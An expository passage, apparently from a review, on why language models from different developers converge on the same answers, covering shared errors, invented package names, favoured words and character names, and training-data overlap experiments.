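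A comparison with people must also use the same measure on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and compared it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors. Cautious forecasts can therefore produce a high correlation without any shared source, so the contrast is hard to interpret unless the people and the models answered the same questions.

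### Answering each other's invented questions

A question about something that does not exist has no correct answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and mark one option as correct. One question was which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". A model then answered each question in a new session, with the options shuffled.

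When the models did not refuse, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In another version, the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the invented concept and based the question on it. The answering model never saw the paragraph, but it chose the marked option 86% of the time. Models generally did best on questions that they or closely related models had written.

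Some of this success came from clues in the questions. The researchers tried 340 of them and scored 35% on the questions written without a paragraph and 55% on those written with one. For most models, the marked option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. The researchers could also use general knowledge of what sounds plausible in physics or law. Their scores are a rough human baseline, which the models beat by 19 percentage points on questions written without a paragraph and 31 on those written with one. Clues in the options don't fully explain the models' success, because the researchers found similar results when the models wrote answers without seeing any options.

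A shared transformer design is not enough for models to do the task, since GPT-NeoX 20B, a transformer released before ChatGPT, could not do it. The base version of Mistral 7B, a newer and smaller model, could do it, so tuning as an assistant is not necessary. Newer models are more capable, which may help them guess what a question writer would choose. Their training text also probably contains more exam-style material and chatbot output. The experiment shows that models give similar answers even when no fact determines the answer, but it does not rule out either explanation.

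### Identical bugs

Coding tasks avoid one weakness of multiple-choice exams, because they don't give the model a list of tempting wrong answers. The task itself can still cause errors, though. In the missile-program experiment, Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, such as the one that led to the mistaken circle through three points. Separate programmers could easily make the same mistake there, just as separate scribes could skip from one word to its next occurrence and leave out the text between.

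Counting joint failures can also miss shared bugs. Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs and found that those that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault, so the programs probably share more bugs than the test results suggest. But a shared bug is good evidence of common data only if the problem itself does not make that bug likely. An identical wrong constant, where the specification gives the right one, would be far stronger evidence than a shared misreading of an ambiguous sentence.

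### Invented package names

Programs often rely on packages, which programmers install by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. There are so many possible names that two models picking uniformly at random would almost never produce the same one.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five models produced 104 of these, or about 5%. In the 2024 study of 16 models that Churilov was repeating, 81% of the invented names appeared in only one model's answers. Most invented names are therefore not shared, but 104 names common to five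 models is far more than random invention could produce.

Random invention is again too weak a baseline, because package names follow conventions. If a question mentions a file format, a model may add "-parser" to the format's name, and so might a person. Of the 104 names, 54 were one character away from a real package's name. Four others followed a pattern used by Ember, a framework for building websites, in which `@ember/service` is a real module inside a larger package but is not a package itself. Churilov suggests that the models either learned the names from the same tutorials, which often refer to packages informally, or extended a naming convention too far, but we can't distinguish between these explanations using the data.

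Some of the apparent errors were correct, and the models agreed on them for that reason, as with Bradley's faulty exam questions. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 names common to all five models. Churilov then checked every name against the live registries and removed some, including 26 that came from correct code. These 26 had looked wrong because the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write `import yaml`.

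Churilov also compared the models in pairs, dividing the number of names that both models invented by the number that at least one invented. The average was 0.22. Each model answered each question only once, so the overlap between two runs of the same model is unknown. An overlap of 0.22 between different models would be high if a model repeated only a third of its own invented names on a second run, but low if it repeated nearly all of them.

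DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, 0.34, and invented 344 of the same names. The two Claude models come from one company and presumably share much of their training data, but their overlap was only 0.18, the second lowest of the ten pairs. If overlap depended only on shared training data, the Claude pair should have had the higher overlap.

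## What shared arbitrary choices show

When asked to name a tree, almost all capable models say oak. Their ability explains why they can name a tree but not why they choose the same one, so something else must influence the choice. That influence may be quite ordinary, since oak is also the first tree that many people think of.

### One-word answers from 105 models

For the October 2026 version of the one-word census, Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and counted exact matches. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. These answers included oak, Sahara (99% of deserts), and carrot (92% of vegetables). In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

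The instruction to reply with one word did not create this agreement, since oak was still the most common answer without it, with about the same share. The instruction did make a difference for categories of names. Picasso was the most common painter among the one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when models could reply freely.

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how rare the answer is among all the other models:

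s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1)/(N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers that anyone gave. Suppose the other models gave 800 answers, 760 of them oak, and named ten different trees. Oak scores −log₂(761/810), or 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named raises V to 11 and scores −log₂(1/811), or 9.7 bits. Adding 1 to the count keeps that score finite. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

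The scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model that gave many answers no other model gave. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits and models from Chinese companies 1.59, so the cause of the common answers is not confined to one country's industry. Six models that Parikh groups as persona-tuned or community-tuned averaged 2.50, though much of their variety came from wider sampling. Under greedy decoding, one of them, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of any model, because its most probable answer was usually the common one.

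### Word frequency and human habits

Parikh compared models' answers with a database of word frequencies and found that the models weren't simply giving the most common word in each category. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models chose among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer would have a 12% share on average, but its actual share was 63%.

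This result rules out only a crude explanation based on pretraining text, in which models choose the words that appear most often overall. Models learn which words follow a particular context, and a word's total frequency is a poor guide to how often people use it as an example of a vegetable. For instance, most uses of "potato" could be in recipes.

People also favour some examples over others. Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed members of the same categories around 2004, counting only each student's first answer. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, the figures were 95% and 31%.

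Training or sampling can amplify a mild human preference into a nearly unanimous answer. Suppose a model asked to name a tree has learned from human text to answer oak 31% of the time and to spread the rest evenly over ten other trees. Sampling at temperature 0.3 would raise oak to about 94%. Two models that learned this same preference from separate pages would then agree about 88% of the time.

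But sharpening keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't change which one is most common. Models and students had the same most common answer in only five of the 14 categories with full data on the students. Oranges made up 14% of the students' fruits but only 3 of 828 model answers. The students were a narrow group, and their answers in a test may differ from the examples that writers choose. Even so, the models' common answers are not simply an exaggeration of what these students said.

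When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same second answer. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of answers were mustard, and among vegetables other than carrot, 83% were broccoli. The common influence therefore affects a whole ranking of answers, not just the top answer.

The word that models pick most often depends on the language. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports the results of asking models to pick a word in 44 languages. "Serendipity" was the most common choice only in English. The most common word meant "sun" in Russian and Spanish, "peace" in Hebrew and Arabic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. These differences in meaning suggest that models learned the choice from text in each language rather than translating one favourite idea, but that text could have been part of either pretraining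 or post-training.

### Traces of a family

Related models also share rarer answers. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models separately, and none shared significantly more unusual answers than expected, given how often each model's answer differed from the common one and how far down the ranking its answers fell. But a single pair shares too few unusual answers for this test to detect much. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, 56 of 93 models had their most similar unusual answers in common with a model from the same family, compared with about 43 expected.

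*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a clearer result for 163 models. For 59.5% of them, the model with the most similar one-token answers came from the same family, compared with 18.4% by chance. Models in the same family may share a pretrained base, in-house tuning data or text written by an earlier release, and any of these could make their answers similar.

### Agreement that comes from a shared procedure

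Models can make the same arbitrary choice without having learned it from any text. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models from four developers logic puzzles with several correct solutions. In one type, the model had to match five labels to five values while avoiding a list of forbidden pairs. Each pair of models had the same most frequent solution on 63% to 91% of these puzzles, compared with about 30% if one model in the pair had chosen at random.

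Hou and Tang explain much of this agreement by the order in which a solver would search. One such solver starts with the label that has the fewest possible values, tries the values in the order given, and stops at the first complete solution. A second solver takes the labels in name order. On new puzzles where the two solvers reached different solutions, all six models' answers matched the first solver's more often, by 26 to 45 percentage points. Reversing the order of the values changes the first solver's solution, and in three models it raised the share of answers giving that new solution by 42 to 49 points.

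The models could also find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added clues that ruled out all but a rarely chosen solution, the models usually gave it.

Capability can explain some arbitrary agreement, because two solvers that work through a list in the same order will stop at the same place. They may have learned the procedure from similar text, but that text did not contain the choice. The same could happen in programming when a task lists several acceptable options. Shuffling the options is an easy check, since agreement that follows the new order probably comes from the procedure. This explanation is harder to apply when models asked to "name a tree" agree on oak, because the prompt gives them no list to work through.

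### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories leave a model far more freedom than puzzles or one-word answers. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of them, "keeper" in 48% and the name Elias in 26.5%.

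Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these stories, and a few, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary, so the 88.3% is not a test of anything by itself. The comparison with other text is better evidence. OLMo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could count the same words there and in 2,700 contemporary novels.

| Uses per million words | Elias | Elara | Lighthouse |
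|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% for stories used in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for those used in preference tuning and 10.9% for those used in reinforcement learning.

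These counts show what OLMo 3 trained on, but not that the 3,053 stories caused its habit. Nobody retrained the model without those stories, and the words are so much rarer in the data than in the output that something must have amplified them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but did not test, that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, and so towards the harmless ones about lighthouses.

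The evidence about the commercial models is weaker still. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably used the preference data that contain these words, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their preference data. The finding about training data therefore applies only to OLMo, an open model, and extending it to the other three is an inference from similar output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates the finding, even for OLMo, by calling the search an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents.

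The source documents may contain another model's habits. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the Think version of OLMo 3, which reasons step by step, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If those models already favoured the name Elias, OLMo could have picked it up from them, and we still wouldn't know where the preference began.

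Parikh found similar evidence for "serendipity", an answer that OLMo 3.1 32B started to give only after supervised fine-tuning. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of those, a model uses a simulated tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". Whichever model wrote that data seems to have had the same tendency to choose the word. Parikh treats this as a correlation and suggests testing it by training a model with and without those examples.

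### Names that differ between companies

Language models' choices of character names overlap only partly, which suggests that text common to all the companies does not fully explain them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, but the most common names varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used Elias most in every language, whereas Gemma 3 27B, also from Google, favoured Tiber in English and did not use it in Spanish or French.

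Except in French, none of the models' five most common names for characters were in the top five in birth and population registers. In French, Leo led both lists, but models gave it to 16.6% of characters, while parents gave it to only 0.7% of babies.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. With few conventional names left, the models' new favourites differed more: Hemlock for Gemma, Veyra for Ministral and Zog for Qwen. In the census, by contrast, nearly all the models that avoided ketchup chose mustard.

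Differences between companies are even clearer in *The Ghost Couple*, in which Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to invent experts. Claude models often used the name Elena Vasquez, sometimes with a colleague named Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne 93% of the time. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, using the name up to 23% of the time, and gave her no regular partner. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

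Web pages that every company crawled can't easily explain a name that only one company's models favour. The company's own post-training data is a better explanation, though how it filters web text could also contribute. The favourites also change quickly. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung believe that Anthropic suppressed the name deliberately, but a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

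Such names may soon spread beyond one company's models. On Zenodo, a public archive for research, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records listed as published in journals that do not exist. The most frequent author on those records was Elena Vasquez, a name that Claude made common, and any developer that crawls them will train on it.

### The dispute over training stages

Researchers disagree about whether models acquire their shared choices in pretraining or in post-training. Choices acquired in pretraining would point to web text that companies share, while choices acquired in post-training would point to similar tuning or a common teacher model.

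Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the similarity originates in pretraining. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, each model's repeated answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages added little. Fine-tuning could have created this similarity or exposed an existing preference, so they ran experiments to find out which.

The researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format but avoided five test topics and the images that models usually attach to them. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. The model clearly favoured one image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, and the fine-tuning examples could not have supplied these images. Its images for hope were more varied.

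The next experiment added one metaphor for each test topic. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share stayed between 1% and 12%. Implausible images had no effect. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers and never to a sandwich.

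Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a common choice but not introduce one. Their own data contradict the claim that it can't introduce one, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Those copies were less than 1% of the training examples, but a much larger share of the examples about metaphors. A developer could easily reach that level for a narrow kind of request if their tuning data repeat a phrase that one model often uses.

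They also tested three base models with no fine-tuning. With a bare prompt, the metaphors varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, each model settled on a few images. The table gives the most common image for each topic and its share of the answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
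| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three models had the same favourite for doubt and for language, even though different organisations had pretrained them. This is good evidence that some common choices exist before post-training begins, as is Parikh's finding that base models usually rank the modal answer first. It doesn't show that the choices came from human writing, because recent web text includes many chatbot replies, and a prompt that imitates a chatbot may lead a model to draw on them. Fortier and colleagues did not trace the preferences to documents in any pretraining corpus, and a preliminary check suggested that corpus frequency alone would not predict the favourites.

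Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar result for random choices such as picking a digit. They worded each request in 100 ways. The base models favoured different digits under different wordings, but after supervised fine-tuning the wording hardly mattered. The fine-tuned models' answers closely followed a pattern the base model had already shown under one of the wordings. On this account, fine-tuning selects one of many patterns learned in pretraining.

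Samanta and colleagues also report that a pattern from one family's base model could predict another family's answers after fine-tuning. They searched 100 patterns for the closest match, which makes a good match easier to find. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained both families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, so the result is weak evidence about rival companies.

The case for post-training rests on how much the tuning data matter. Karouzos and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo 3 built from the same base model, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and was fine-tuned on text from a wider range of sources, which brought variety back up to 38% below the base. Preference tuning then removed another 23 percentage points. Models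 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Pretraining can't explain these differences because it was the same in every case.

But Karouzos and colleagues measured how similar each model's answers were to each other. A model can become more repetitive while moving away from other models, as Claude did when it settled on gouda. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 directly. The average distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning brought the content of their answers closer together, although their opening and closing phrases grew further apart. Here too, one institute had tuned both models.

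These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Base models already tend to give some common answers, and post-training makes them give those answers far more consistently. The tuning data affects how strong this effect is and can occasionally introduce a new common answer, as "serendipity" and the repeated metaphor show. It is still unclear how much of the original tendency came from human text and how much from older models' text in the pretraining corpus.

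### Whether models are growing more alike

In one study, different companies' models gave more similar answers over time, which might be another clue about whether they share training data. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave two sets of open-ended requests to 68 models that 12 companies had released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the releases into nine periods and compared each model only with other companies' models from the same period. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For 100 requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Distances also fell in all 1,000 random selections of one model per company and period.

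Comparing models only across companies does not remove the overlap between those companies' training data. Patel and colleagues list distillation, shared training data and common training techniques as possible causes, but did not measure them. All three may have increased over the period, so the trend is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

Whether newer models give more similar answers depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures. The distance between embeddings of whole answers fell by 10%, as Patel and colleagues would expect. But the distance rose by 9.6% when Qiu and colleagues matched the answers sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with people's judgements of meaning. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed the models' answers becoming less similar. Newer models seem to share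 broad themes while differing more in detail and wording.

When making arbitrary choices in Parikh's census, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models generally gave more common answers than older ones, but several recent Claude models gave less common ones. Across the six largest developers, the trend was not statistically significant once Parikh separated small models from large ones.

If two rival companies' models both call a lighthouse keeper Elias, the match is strong evidence of a common influence, because human novelists rarely use the name. But it hardly helps to identify that influence, because the match would be unsurprising whether the companies trained on the same stories, tuned their models towards similar tastes, or used text from an older model that already favoured the name.

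## Experiments that control how much training data models share

Researchers who train the models themselves can test one cause of similarity at a time, whereas a match such as the name Elias doesn't show which common influence produced it. They train pairs of models, varying only how much data the two models in a pair share, and measure how similar each pair is. If similarity rises with the overlap, the overlap must have caused the rise. This is the most direct test because it shows what the models would be like without the shared data, which anyone arguing from similar answers has to assume. Training is expensive, so most of the experiments have used small models, and many have used images.

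### Varying the overlap in steps

For each pair of models, Li and colleagues built two training sets of equal size that shared a proportion α of the items in every category. They chose values of α from 0 to 1. If each set had 1,000 cat pictures and α was 0.3, the two sets would share 300 of them.

The pairs included image classifiers, networks that compress and rebuild images, and small language models trained on Shakespeare or on simple children's stories. For the language models, Li and colleagues cut the text into 80 equal blocks and divided the blocks between the two sets. They ran each image experiment with ten random seeds and each text experiment with six. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so using several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

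They then compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Each network arranges these numbers in its own way, so comparing them one by one would be meaningless. Li and colleagues instead used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between inputs. For each model, they made a table whose entry K(i,j) measures how similar the representations of inputs i and j are. If L is the other model's table, and both tables have had their averages subtracted, then

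CKA = ΣK(i,j)L(i,j) / √(ΣK(i,j)² × ΣL(i,j)²)

This score is also a cosine, but it compares whole tables. If both models represent an oak and a maple as similar and a steel bolt as different, the score will be high, even if the models use different numbers to represent them.

CKA rose steadily with α for the classifiers and the language models, both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. The networks that rebuild images showed a few exceptions, which Li and colleagues attribute to those networks' small size. Even at α = 0, both training sets came from the same collection, so the experiment isolates the effect of sharing identical items and does not test models trained on data from different sources.

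Li and colleagues also tested whether similar tasks make models similar, which is closer to the shared-capability explanation. They first varied how many categories both models learned. Similarity usually rose with the number of shared categories, although on two image collections it fell when the test pictures came from familiar categories. But models that shared a category also shared its training pictures, so this experiment changed the data and the task together.

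To separate them, the researchers made a set of pictures that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. Both models in a pair trained on the same pictures, and only the labels changed. At the lowest level of task overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of them shared. At the highest level, both learned all three. CKA rose with task overlap. However, the number of possible labels also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, and this greater detail in the tasks could itself have made the representations more similar.

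Li and colleagues also measured how much knowing the overlap helps to predict the similarity, using the mutual information between overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both rose together, so similarity was most consistently related to overlap when both kinds increased. These figures don't measure how much overlap changes similarity. They are also weak evidence that task overlap predicts similarity better than data overlap does, because the task figure comes from one kind of network and one set of pictures, while the others average over several.

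The language models were far too small to answer a programming question. One trained on Shakespeare continued "Do you not hear" with a garbled scene in which Hamlet and Ophelia enter to music. Both models in every pair also had the same design. The experiments therefore show that overlap in training data can make representations more alike, but not how much it contributes to the similarity of commercial models, or whether it makes those models' written answers more alike.

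### Shared samples and shared failures

An earlier experiment by Bommasani and colleagues did measure outputs, using simple models that predicted things about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The data were German loan contracts and American census records. In the "fixed" condition, all the models trained on the same sample of n people. In the "disjoint" condition, each model trained on its own sample of n people from the same population.

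The researchers divided the share of people whom every model got wrong by the share expected if the errors were independent. For example, if two models are expected to both be wrong about 4% of people but are both wrong about 6%, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio was usually higher when the models had trained on the same sample. Their error rates were almost identical either way, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the models were wrong about the same people more often.

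There were exceptions, and the difference between the conditions disappeared as the samples grew. This is expected, because two large samples from one population contain nearly the same information. Two large text corpora should likewise share common patterns, such as calling a loop counter `i`. But a detail that appears in only a handful of documents may be missing from even a very large corpus.

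Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues built some image classifiers on CLIP, a model pretrained on a large set of pictures and captions, and trained others from scratch on celebrity photos. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the classifiers trained from scratch failed together most. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the classifiers built on it from learning peculiarities of the celebrity photos.

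### Training on separate data

Another approach is to remove all overlap in training data and see how much similarity remains. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, following up an observation by Nakkiran and Bansal. They split labelled images into two halves, trained a network on each half, and counted how often the two networks labelled new images differently. The networks disagreed about as often as a single network was wrong. Networks that were wrong on 10% of images, for example, would disagree on about 10% or 11%.

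This 10% disagreement is much lower than the 19% expected if the networks' errors were independent and evenly spread across the ten possible labels. The networks disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so this can happen on at most 10% of the images, which accounts for at most 5% per network. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 5% of the images, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. They make these joint errors even though they had no training images in common. However, the networks had the same design, their images came from one collection, and some images are hard for any network.

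Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues then trained both networks on the same images, changing only the starting weights or the order of the images. Networks with a 10% error rate would then disagree about 8% to 10% of the time. Sharing every image instead of none therefore removed at most about a third of the disagreement.

They attribute the match between error and disagreement to calibration. If, over many training runs, a share q(k) of the networks gives an image the label k, and k is correct with that same probability, then a randomly chosen network is right with probability Σq(k)². Two randomly chosen networks agree with the same probability, so the error and disagreement rates are both 1 − Σq(k)². Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can deteriorate as networks disagree more, so the match may fail on difficult or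 unfamiliar images.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models, which are image generators that turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. The researchers had removed near-duplicate photos, and each model in a pair learned from a different set of celebrity faces. They then gave both models the same starting noise.

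With 100 or fewer training photos, each model produced near-copies of its own photos, so the two models' pictures differed. With 1,000, the pictures were distorted versions of training photos. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any photo in either training set. The researchers found the same pattern with pictures of bedrooms and with a second network design.

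The models became more alike as they gained data, even though their training sets did not overlap. Copying made their outputs differ, because each model reproduced its own training photos. High similarity between models can therefore be a sign that they have learned the general pattern and stopped reproducing particular items.

The comparison with chatbots has several limits. Starting both models from the same noise removed the randomness of sampling, so the experiment is more like comparing two language models' probabilities than comparing single answers. The convergence was imperfect, and some pairs of pictures drifted apart midway through the process. Both models in a pair had the same design, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue favours the kind of regularity found in photographs. When they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, which loses no information, the network was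 much worse at removing noise.

These experiments show that models can become very similar without any identical training items. But the two training sets always came from the same collection, as in the earlier example of a web split at random between two companies, so the source of the data may still matter.

### Language models without common text

Language models can make different predictions even when they share all their training data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. Their predictions converged for frequent words and for function words such as "the". For other words, their predictions could be less alike after training than before. Models can therefore become more accurate overall while diverging on rarer words, where distinctive vocabulary choices usually appear.

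For language models, the closest counterpart to training on separate photos is training on separate languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examined transformers each trained on a single language, such as English or German. Given translations of the same sentences, the models produced representations that a simple rotation could align. The match improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages, and held between models from different research groups. The same rotation could also transfer factual content from one model to another.

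This separates the training data more than splitting one collection in half does, because the two models train on hardly any of the same sentences. But their sources are still related, because English and German writers report the same events and translate each other's books, so two corpora can share content even when they have no text in common. The similarity is also in the models' internal representations, so their answers could still differ. For example, two models could represent "tree" in the same way while one prefers to name an oak and the other a beech.

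*Double Trouble* (2026) provides evidence that the rest of the training data matters too. It compared small, 310-million-parameter models trained on either English alone or English and a second language. Adding the second language changed how the models represented new English concepts more than changing the random seed did, even when the models agreed on familiar English words. The study used only one seed for each bilingual model and did not test whether the models' answers changed.

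Models trained only on openly licensed, historical or synthetic text could extend these tests because they share less training data with models trained on the whole web, but none would provide a clean comparison for code. Openly licensed collections often include Wikipedia and public software, which ordinary crawls also contain. Synthetic text reproduces patterns from the model that generated it. Using text from before the computer age would remove most overlap with modern corpora, but a model trained on it would not learn any programming language.

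### The hypothesis that models converge on one picture of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models trained on different data might become alike because capable networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and models trained on different ones gradually learn to represent the same underlying reality.

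Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect capable models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which stops large ones from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways. All three would make capable models similar even if their training data had no documents in common.

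They illustrate the idea with a simplified mathematical world. Some kinds of learner represent items a and b so that the inner product of their vectors approximates, up to a constant,

log[P(a | b)/P(a)]

where P(a | b) is the probability that a occurs near b. If orange appears near yellow three times as often as its overall frequency would suggest, the value is log 3. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event without losing information, these ratios would be the same in both, and a model of either would learn the same relations. In practice, Huh and colleagues found that colours had roughly the same arrangement whether they calculated it from pictures or from text.

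Huh and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of 78 vision models. For a given picture, they recorded which other pictures each model represented as closest to it, then counted how many of these neighbours two models shared. Models that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models about which pictures and captions belonged together. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong alignment or major differences.

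Later work has challenged both the measurements and their interpretation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalibrated the similarity scores. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that paper argues that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the agreement between vision and language models weakened considerably in larger tests, though coarse similarities in meaning remained.

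Whether models converge also depends on how researchers measure agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that larger models were more alike in which items they represented as related, even after calibration, but the exact distances between items matched much less. Shang and colleagues defend the hypothesis by comparing directions, such as the step from "cat" to "dog". After rotating the models' representations to align them, they found an average cosine of 0.91 between language models for these directions, but only 0.36 for the positions of the concepts. Untrained networks scored near zero for directions, so the models' design alone does not produce the agreement.

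With CKA, by contrast, untrained networks scored higher than trained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained models. A high CKA score between models of similar design is therefore poor evidence of shared learning by itself. The experiments by Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they kept the design the same while changing the overlap in training data.

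Usama and Chang also found that similar representations were not associated with similar answers. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Representations were also more alike on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before an answer took shape and 0.274 in the layers after. So an increase in internal similarity, like the one Li and colleagues produced, may not make the written answers more alike.

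Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on the problems that most models solved and 0.76 on those that most failed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, and they predict the same for formal logic and symbol manipulation. If they are right, tightly specified programming problems should show the same pattern. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test.

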